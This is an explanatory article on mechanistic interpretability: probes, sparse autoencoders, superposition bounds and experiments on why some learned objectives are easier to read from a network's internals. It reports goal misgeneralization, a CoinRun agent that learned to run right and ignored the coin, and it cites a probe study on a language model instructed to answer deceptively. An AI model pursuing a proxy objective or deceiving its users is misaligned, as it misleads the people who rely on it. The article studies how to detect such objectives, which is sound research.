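# Why some learned objectives are easier to read from a neural network's internals than others

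## What it means to read an objective from inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network scores well on examples. The designers choose how to score the network but not which rule it ends up following, and several different rules may earn the same score. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these rules from the numbers inside the network. Researchers find some rules easily and fail to find others, even when the network follows both equally well.

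### The coin at the end of the level

The usual small example comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

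The example separates three things that people often call "the objective". The training loss is the quantity that training reduces; in reinforcement learning it derives from the reward. The intended goal is what the designers had in mind, which was collecting coins. The learned objective is what the trained network computes or pursues, which here appears to be "go right". While the coin stayed at the right-hand end, researchers could not distinguish the intended goal from the learned objective by the agent's score. A learned objective need not be a goal; in a network that adds numbers, it is the network's rule for adding. Researchers also deliberately train some learned objectives into networks, called "planted behaviours", so that they know the right answer when they test a method.

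Even "go right" is an inference from behaviour, and "go to the wall" would explain the first experiment just as well. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The system had therefore learned two conflicting substitutes for the intended goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) likewise found that a network pursued several goals depending on context, so there may be no single objective to read.

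Success rates are a poor guide to what an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the higher score is weak evidence that the first agent had even partly grasped the task. The training data are a much better guide. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results, and in the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. Two agents can therefore behave almost alike on ordinary levels but have learned different things, and that difference must lie somewhere in their parameters.

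### Activations, weights and the tools for reading them

When a frame of the game enters the network, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, which change with every frame. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer computes its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes or represents, such as "coin on the left" or "wall ahead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a feature to affect what the network does. The looser definition is more convenient here because someone reading the network may not yet know whether it uses a given feature, and wants to find out.

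To find a concept such as "coin" inside a network, researchers mostly look for a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons. They don't rely on single neurons because these often respond to several unrelated things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge that networks represent some concepts as directions, but that some models do not represent every concept this way.

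A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named property from activations. To build one for the coin agent, a researcher collects frames, labels each by whether the coin is to the left or right, and records the activations h of some layer. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum w·h + b that is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the signs also match the labels on new frames, a reader can recover the coin's side from that layer.

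A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels. It rewrites h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a long learned list and nearly all the amounts f are zero on any one input. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which a given f is large and tries to name what it represents. The sum does not capture everything in h. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a list of 16 million directions, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The list also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one.

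Both tools work on activations, which makes them poorly suited to an objective like "go right". A probe needs frames with and without the property it detects, but the agent's preference for the right is the same in every frame. The preference is a constant bias in how the network turns pictures into moves, so the weights are a more natural place to look for it. A weight-space method tries to infer what a network does from its weights, or from how they changed in training. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats networks themselves as objects of analysis. According to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), some of the first work of this kind predicted undocumented facts about a network, such as its training dataset. One difficulty is that reordering the hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the same objective can appear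 as many different arrangements of weights.

### What the reader has to supply

An objective is legible to the extent that a simple reader can recover it from the network's internals with little data and little prior knowledge of what to look for. Legibility therefore depends on both the objective and the reader, so a fair comparison of two results has to account for how complex each reader was, how much data it used, and how much prior knowledge was built into it.

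Labels are the reader's most common contribution, and a large one, because someone who can label frames by the coin's position already has the concept of a coin. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing can only find concepts that researchers were already looking for. A reader may also bring a more powerful probe, with hidden layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a nonlinear probe can recover a feature that every linear probe misses, so a low linear score does not prove that the feature is absent.

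Another aid is a comparison model, typically the same network before fine-tuning (further training). Subtracting one from the other removes most of what the reader doesn't care about, but it can also make old features appear new. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and current dictionary methods, which include sparse autoencoders, can't distinguish such a feature from a new one. Finally, the reader may start from a guess. Choosing between "coin" and "right" is far easier than naming the objective with no candidates, and researchers could run the permeable wall test only because somebody had already thought of the wall as a candidate.

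### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may itself learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the network. The coin agent's early layers still contain much of the information in the image, so a large enough probe could work out the coin's position from them as it could from the raw pixels. Its success would reveal nothing about what the agent had learned.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to check whether a probe had memorised its answers. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also set a control task, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised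 them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on the real tags and lowered its score on the random ones to 80.6%. A linear probe also read parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Their selectivities differed much more, at 20.6 and 31.4. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists this among the reasons why a raw probe score means little without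 a baseline.

A linear probe may still be the wrong choice. On a harder task, predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. The extra points may reflect syntax that ELMo encodes nonlinearly. They may also come from the probe learning the task itself, since the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0% on the matching control task. Control tasks have drawn objections too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task fixes one tag per word, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the ideal solver of the control only memorises and the task hardly resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures effort along with accuracy, using the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to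 someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many parameters or many examples makes the message longer. This measure is close to the sense of "legible" used here.

### Detecting, naming, use and explanation

Claims to have read an objective conflate at least four different results. Detection means showing that something is there. For example, a researcher might find that activations differ between an agent trained with the coin fixed and one trained with scattered coins, without knowing what the difference represents. Naming means identifying what it represents. Showing use means establishing that the network's behaviour depends on it, and explanation means giving the steps by which the network computes it and acts on it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim and caution that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the one below.

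When two properties occur together, it is easy to name the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues traced which pixels most affected the critic's estimate and found the end wall highlighted at least as strongly as the coin. The two always appear side by side on training levels, so a probe trained on those frames to detect "coin ahead" could instead be detecting "wall ahead", and more data of the same kind would not correct the label.

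To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the True/False answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the features were ranked on one set of statements and tested on another, the gap between the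 shared features and the probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, but the probe's weights were still a poor guide to which features the model used.

A successful intervention does not establish how the network normally produces a behaviour. Suppose that adding some direction to the coin agent's activations makes the agent turn back for the coin. The direction then influences the choice of move, but as Barez and colleagues note of such experiments, it may act on several features at once or through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A good test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour in situations that were not used to build it.

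Around 2023 some researchers proposed to search directly for the objective, which they defined as the criterion by which an agent's internal machinery selects actions. They reasoned that this criterion must leave traces in the network. For example, an agent that heads for cheese in a maze has to carry the cheese's position forward to the layers that pick a move. The follow-up *notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* suggest two places to look. The target might be encoded in a function that assigns values to states of the world, in which case a reader could isolate the function and search for the state it assigns the highest value. Or a few variables might represent the target. The author warns that the post is low quality, and both ideas assume that the network's internals are neatly organized. An agent that has only learned to move right may have neither the function nor the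 variables.

### Properties that might matter

Locality might predict how easily an objective can be read. It is the extent to which a computation stays within a few parts of the network or a few positions of the input. Most tools inspect one layer or one position at a time. Such a tool could capture all of "coin ahead", which depends on a small patch of the frame, but might capture only parts of "the safest route to the end", which depends on the entire level.

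Compositionality is the extent to which an objective consists of simpler parts that the network computes separately and then combines. It could make an objective easier to read, because the parts may be familiar things that already have labels, such as enemies and gaps, and a simple probe may detect each one. It could also make the objective harder to read, because the rule for combining the parts may not be linear. For example, if the agent jumps when exactly one of two conditions holds, no weighted sum of the two conditions expresses the rule, so a linear probe might detect both conditions but miss the objective.

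Sparsity can mean that few features are active at once, which should make an objective easier to read because there is less other activity to confuse the reader. It can also mean that a particular feature is rarely active. Such a feature interferes less with others, but it leaves the reader with few examples. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million may never turn up in the data used to look for it.

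Sparsity matters partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 1,000 features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. An objective stored this way should be harder to read than one with its own direction, and interference should affect a linear probe more than a reader that can exploit sparsity. How much harder the objective is to read depends on the number of features, how often they are active together and the kind of reader, and for simple models this can be derived mathematically.

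## What theory says about sparse and overlapping features

The mathematics of superposition starts from a simple model of a layer. An input has d features with values f₁, …, f_d, most of them zero, and the layer has m dimensions, fewer than d. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature values:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or h = Wf for short.

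To read feature i linearly, a reader takes the dot product of h with a probe direction vᵢ. The result is the feature's own term, fᵢ(vᵢ·wᵢ), plus an interference term, fⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ), for every other active feature j. With more features than dimensions, no choice of probes can make all the interference terms zero. The amount of interference depends on k, the number of features active at once, because inactive features add nothing.

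### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a single dimension stores the difference between two independent features, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so h is 1 if only the first feature is active, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are.

A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to h gives f₁, and applying it to −h gives f₂. The result is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². R² is the share of a feature's variance that the reader explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the ReLU reader achieves R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

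The best linear estimate of f₁ has an R² of exactly 1/2 at every p. Half the variance of h comes from the second feature, and rescaling h can't remove it. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because it shrinks both features' contributions to that variance by the same factor.

This gap concerns estimates of the feature's value. A linear probe that estimates the value poorly can still work well as a classifier, because the test "h is greater than ½" detects the first feature with the same errors as the ReLU.

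Nonlinear readers have limits too. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A ReLU reader recovers any one of them exactly if it is the only one active. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no reader can tell those two inputs apart.

### How wide the layer must be

For larger numbers of features, the classical answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. If at most k of d features are active and the directions are suitable (random ones usually are), a width of about k log(d/k) is enough to recover the feature values exactly. The reader searches all the lists of feature values that would produce h for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours lists with few nonzero entries. This method, called sparse optimisation, requires the reader to solve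 a new problem for every input.

A linear probe applies the same weights to every input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read each of d features to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. They proved that a width of order k² log d is enough and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.

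The first half of the proof requires any two directions to overlap by less than ε/k, so that k active features add less than k × ε/k = ε of interference. Two random directions in m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m, so overlaps of ε/k need a width m of about k²/ε². The factor log d arises because the condition must hold for every pair.

The second half has to cover arrangements in which a probe doesn't point along the feature it reads. The directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap without interfering if the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy direction and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat direction. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all products vᵢ·wⱼ between feature directions and probes, which should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. If m is small, vectors with m dimensions cannot produce a table that close to the ideal, so any large group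 of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some probe has this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those k makes the probe fail. The bound still holds if the probe includes a constant and a ReLU.

Shi and colleagues summarise this result by saying that one linear map needs a width "nearly quadratic in their number", where the number is k, the features active at once. The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, d, so for a fixed k the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the width.

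Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, 100 of them active. They estimate that recovering the features requires a width of about 920 dimensions with sparse optimisation and about 20,000 with a linear readout. A typical language model's width of 4,096 lies between the two, which suggests that such a model could store features that no linear probe can read.

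Both figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal one. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse optimisation became reliable at about twice the formula's width, which would be roughly 1,840 dimensions here, still well under 4,096. The figure of 20,000 is less secure, because the lower bound on reading feature values applies only if the permitted error exceeds √5 × k^1.5/√d. That is about 2.2 here, more than twice the largest value a feature can take. The example shows how differently the two requirements grow, but it doesn't establish that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear probes.

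### Worst cases and typical cases

A guarantee for every combination of features also covers combinations that never occur, so it helps to estimate the noise on an ordinary input. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents a million features, each with a random direction of length 1, and 100 of them are active at value 1. Each feature's reading is the dot product of the layer's activation vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of 100 such products, so its standard deviation is √(100/4096), or about 0.16. An active feature's reading is about 1, with almost the same noise.

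Suppose the reader counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so an inactive feature exceeds it about 0.07% of the time. Over a million features, this gives about 690 false alarms alongside 100 true detections. With a threshold of 0.8, the expected number of false alarms falls below one, and the reader still catches about 90% of the active features. A linear readout can therefore recover most of the active features at a fifth of the width in the published example.

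In the worst case for any one feature, an adversary could activate the 100 other features whose directions are most similar to its own. Their combined interference would be about 6.2, or six times the reading of a feature that is actually active. That is about 40 standard deviations from the average, so a random combination would practically never produce it. The quadratic bound has to cover this input, even though a reader who cares about ordinary inputs can ignore it.

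Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, formalized this kind of reasoning as a theorem. The theorem assumes that feature directions are random and that the set of active features is chosen independently of them. Without other noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) keeps the error on every feature below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k, whereas the worst-case requirement grows roughly as k².

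For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. It does not guarantee that 4,096 dimensions are enough, because it requires all million readings to be accurate at once, and the calculation above left hundreds inaccurate. Its result is better compared with the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof. With the same tolerance and chance of failure, that proof's explicit constants give about 2.6 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give every feature its own. Most of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from requiring success on every combination of active features.

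False alarms are a bigger problem when the feature is rare. Suppose a named feature is active on one input in a million and other features interfere with it as above. A threshold of 0.5 would produce about 690 false alarms for each true detection, while a threshold of 0.8 would produce about one false alarm for every six true detections. The same information is present in both cases, but the reader needs examples of the feature to know where to set the threshold, and examples of a rare feature are scarce.

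### New combinations of familiar features

The typical case assumes that features combine at random. In real data, some combinations are common and others never occur, and a probe may learn to depend on the common ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations. They generated lists of features, usually with 10 active at a time, gave each active feature a value between 0 and 1, and used a random matrix to mix them into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

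A linear probe can do well in training by treating first-half features as evidence for feature 1, much as a probe for the coin in CoinRun could rely on the wall behind it. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, the linear probe was right on 68% of the new combinations. A classifier using feature values found by sparse optimisation was right on 88%, even though it had to learn the feature directions from data. When the true directions were supplied, accuracy was about 97% at every size tested, from 50 features to 10,000. The activations therefore contained the answer at every size, but the linear probe had learned a way of extracting it that often failed on new combinations.

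Sparse autoencoders did no better than probes on the raw activations. An autoencoder could fail because it has learned the wrong directions or because its encoder, which estimates all the feature values in one step, is too crude. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' directions and replaced the encoder with a full search on each input. The recovered features still correlated with the true ones at only about 0.15 to 0.4, so the directions were the main problem. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for feature values and adjusting the directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95 when the number of features was moderate. One autoencoder design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, learned good directions for 100 features, but at 5,000 features neither the autoencoders nor the classical method did.

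The guarantees of compressed sensing are of limited use to an interpretability researcher because they assume that W is known, and nobody knows W for a trained network. A labelled probe avoids much of this difficulty because it has to learn only one direction, so checking for one suspected feature can be easy even when recovering all of them is infeasible. At 10,000 features, linear probes trained on the full list of true values recovered the features with an average correlation of 0.07. For the single labelled feature, they still ranked an input with the feature above one without it about 93% of the time, even on new combinations.

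The same researchers compared these methods on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from real language models. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse optimisation with learned directions averaged 95.8%, a linear probe on raw activations 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the scores were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2% respectively. These margins are small, and the test texts resembled the training texts because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. So far, the large failures on new combinations have been shown only on synthetic data.

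The network's later layers also have to use these features. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the geometry of a network's features to predict its errors on combinations of concepts. It argues that the next layer may not use the best available probe directions. If so, someone probing the network might correctly decode a combination that the network itself mishandles, and the probe's result would be a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

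### Features that occur together

Correlation between features can also make them easier to read. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts, their directions can overlap without causing much error, because interference from one usually raises the reading of the other when it should be high. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference. They studied it in an autoencoder whose input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder had to compress this record into a much narrower layer and then reconstruct it.

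The network's vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, in calendar order. No two were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The network reconstructed the word "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in real text but close to zero when it was the only word in the input. Much of the evidence for "Beatles" came from related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, which improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at an R² of 0.5, and another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

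Correlated features are easier to read in familiar contexts but harder to separate from the features they usually occur with. A probe for "Beatles" trained on ordinary text would partly detect Lennon and McCartney. In an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", the features that usually occur together are missing or misleading, so they no longer help in the cases where researchers most want to know what the network represents.

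Some orderly arrangements of features do not come from correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Every pair of cities occurred equally often. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%. A continuous quantity that a task depends on may therefore occupy very few directions and be easy to read, even though it applies to thousands of different inputs.

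### Storing a feature and computing a new one

So far the layer has only had to preserve features it receives. An objective usually requires computing new ones, such as "there is an enemy ahead and a gap behind it". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. For a broad class of tasks, including the logical AND of pairs of features, computing n outputs requires at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons, while storing n features can take as few as order log n.

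The proof starts from the fact that a network that can compute any chosen list of n ANDs needs enough parameters to specify the list, which takes about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and m neurons in each has about m² connections, so m² must be at least about n log n. If all constants are set to one, a million features need about 20 dimensions for storage and about 4,500 neurons for computation. As in the earlier example, only the contrast between the two numbers is meaningful. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to a network design that can perform every task in the family, and that a single specialised task may need far less.

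Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a network can share neurons in this way. In their construction, one layer computes the AND of every pair of d features with roughly d^⅔ neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are active. A reader who knows the weights can recover a particular AND by averaging all the neurons connected to both of its inputs. Someone examining neurons one at a time would miss it, because no neuron represents only that AND.

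According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND approximately readable. A probe for "enemy and gap" might therefore succeed on a network that never learned to use the combination, just as Hewitt and Liang's probe read parts of speech from an untrained network.

The capacity needed for computing also depends on the details of the layer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) identifies a regime in which computing a conjunction (an AND of several features) takes no more capacity than recovering its inputs. The layer's bias sets how much input a neuron needs before it fires. With a badly set bias, a layer that could have handled N features can handle only about the fourth root of N. Computing therefore takes much more capacity than storing for some families of tasks, but no more for some individual tasks.

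Training may not find these compact schemes either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the features and dropped the rest, which therefore could not be read from its internals. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons.

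### Evidence from trained language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot measure d, k or W directly and have to look for indirect evidence of them. In an early attempt, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe with one neuron works nearly as well as one with many, the feature may have a dedicated neuron.

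In early layers, features such as the phrase "social security" were spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, broader properties such as "this is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons. This fits the idea that a network shares dimensions among its many rare features and reserves some for the few that matter on many inputs. On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature, although some features split into finer ones and many did not change. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that they could not prove any neuron was dedicated to a single feature, because they would have to rule out every other feature it might respond to.

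A second line of evidence comes from how models improve with size. If directions in a layer of width m look random, their average squared overlap is 1/m, and a simple model predicts that the loss due to interference also falls as 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted open-weight language models and found that loss fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

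If language models store features too densely to be read in one step, autoencoders that refine their estimate over several steps should do better. Vompa tested this on Qwen3-4B by replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions and measuring how much the model's loss rose. The loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step autoencoder, by 0.041 with one that picked out features one at a time over 32 steps, and by 0.132 with one that adjusted all its estimates together over 16 steps. Vompa attributes the difference to the model's activations, in which a few features are much stronger than the rest and are best removed first. Iteration therefore helps only if the method suits the distribution of feature strengths.

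### What the theory predicts about learned objectives

The clearest prediction is that an objective should be easier to read when few other features are active, and that the total number of features the network can represent should matter much less. In Vompa's formula, doubling the total from one million to two million raises the required width by less than 4%, whereas doubling the number active at once doubles the required width.

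An objective that matters on many inputs should also be easier to read than one that matters on few. In the simplified models that Shi and colleagues review, training gives the most important features a dimension each, has moderately important ones share dimensions, and drops the least important. A rarely active feature would tend to share dimensions. Objectives that depend on one continuous quantity, like the city coordinates, should be easy to read. Objectives that depend on an unusual combination of features should be hard to find without labels, and a probe for one of those features may fail when the feature appears in a new combination.

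These predictions depend on the strong assumptions, built into the model h = Wf, that each feature has a fixed direction and that the features' contributions add. Most of the bounds describe what is possible with well-chosen or random directions, but a trained network's directions depend on its data, its loss and the order in which it learned features, including any bias towards simple ones. The theory also covers only properties that vary from input to input, not a constant tendency such as the CoinRun agent's preference for moving right.

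## Experiments with features of known difficulty

How a trained network stores its features depends partly on the training process. Researchers can study this by building datasets in which they know how hard each feature is to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained each network to predict several unrelated features through separate outputs. In most experiments, training continued until the network predicted every feature accurately on new inputs, so poor learning could not explain any difference in how easy the features were to find inside the network.

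### Copying one input and adding four

The basic experiment used a plain feedforward network with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Its input was a list of 32 binary values (64, according to the appendix), most of them random noise that the network had to ignore. The easy feature was a copy of one input, A. The hard feature was the parity of four other inputs, meaning their sum modulo 2:

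easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Parity is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are 1. Someone who knows W, X and Y but not Z can only guess the parity, and no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with it, so the network has to compute it in nonlinear steps. In the main runs, the researchers copied A across four input positions so that both features involved the same number of inputs. Using one position instead made little difference.

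The network learned the easy feature almost at once and parity much later, but it ended with perfect accuracy on both. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the layer's activations from the feature's value, and calculated the share of variance the feature explains:

share = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

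A probe works in the opposite direction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for parity.

We can turn these shares into distances. If a binary feature equals 1 with probability p, and switching it on moves the average activation vector by a distance D, the feature explains a variance of p(1 − p)D². Both features were on half the time, so a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moved the average activation vector about √10, or 3.2, times as far as the hard one did.

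A linear probe can still read parity perfectly from this layer. The network computes its parity output as a weighted sum of these activations, and that output is always right, so a probe with the same weights would score 100%. How much variance a feature explains is therefore different from how accurately a probe can decode it.

The researchers also checked that the network used the directions they had found. They took the difference between the average activations with a feature on and with it off, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and did not affect its other answer unless the change was extremely large. Parity flipped with smaller changes, as expected from the distances.

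### Why parity explains so little variance

One possible cause is that the network learns parity later than the easy feature. Even before training, when the weights are random, a linear probe can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. To separate learning order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on parity alone until they mastered it, then added the easy feature. This narrowed the gap in variance explained, but the easy feature still explained more. Training on the easy feature first gave almost the same result as training on both together.

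The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning parity. In a unit-by-unit analysis of one network, the units that came to carry the most information about parity had earlier carried the most about the easy feature. These units responded more strongly to the easy feature as they learned parity, so learning a hard feature can make an easy one more conspicuous.

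The other cause is that a network can encode parity in more ways. For example, it might first count how many of the four inputs are 1. Counts of 1 and 3 have the same parity, but the network may give them different activations, and a regression on parity alone leaves that difference unexplained. To allow for every such scheme, the researchers predicted the activations from 16 indicator variables, one for each possible pattern of W, X, Y and Z. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these indicators.

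When both features were trained together, a large gap remained even on this measure. Training parity first eliminated the gap and sometimes put parity slightly ahead. Together, later learning and the variety of encodings therefore account for the bias in this network. However, some of what the 16-pattern measure counts may be leftover information about the inputs that plays no part in computing parity, because even in an untrained network the patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does. The measure also requires knowing which four inputs matter, which someone looking for an unknown objective would not know.

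### Frequency, company and training choices

To test the effect of frequency, the researchers trained networks on two easy features and two parity features. One of each kind was on in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty, although the networks' outputs were perfect for all four. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier. But part of the effect is arithmetic, because a feature that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. A rare feature that changed the activations by the same amount as a common one would therefore explain only 36% as much variance.

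*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that predicting the order in which a network learns tasks requires knowing both their frequency and their complexity, and that a network may learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task is more complex.

A feature's share also depends on what else the network has to learn. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features of varying difficulty, adding easy ones reduced the shares of the others, while adding hard ones increased the shares of the easier ones. Hard features were also concentrated in fewer units. This kind of sparsity, which is different from a feature being rarely active, could help someone who examines units one at a time. But most units that carried information about parity responded more strongly to the easy feature, so a researcher might label them with the easy feature instead.

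Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features, as did networks whose weights started smaller. Width had little effect. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, hardly mattered without dropout, which switches off random units during training. With moderate dropout, several optimisers, including the widely used Adam, produced networks in which parity explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

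This reversal appeared only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when accuracy on parity had reached 90–95%. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, kept the usual bias when trained with dropout on sequences of letters. The researchers therefore expect large models, which developers rarely train to full convergence, to resemble the earlier stage.

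### Letters, brackets, sentences and images

The letter experiments used transformers with an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the answers one at a time. Each model reported eight features of a 40-letter string. The simplest was whether a group of letters matched a target exactly, and the hardest was the parity of the number of matches. In the decoder's last layer, simpler features generally explained more variance, as did features the model had to report earlier. In the encoder, no feature explained much, but features that depended on more letters tended to explain more. Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature in the decoder when the model reported it, so competition within a single activation vector can't fully explain the bias.

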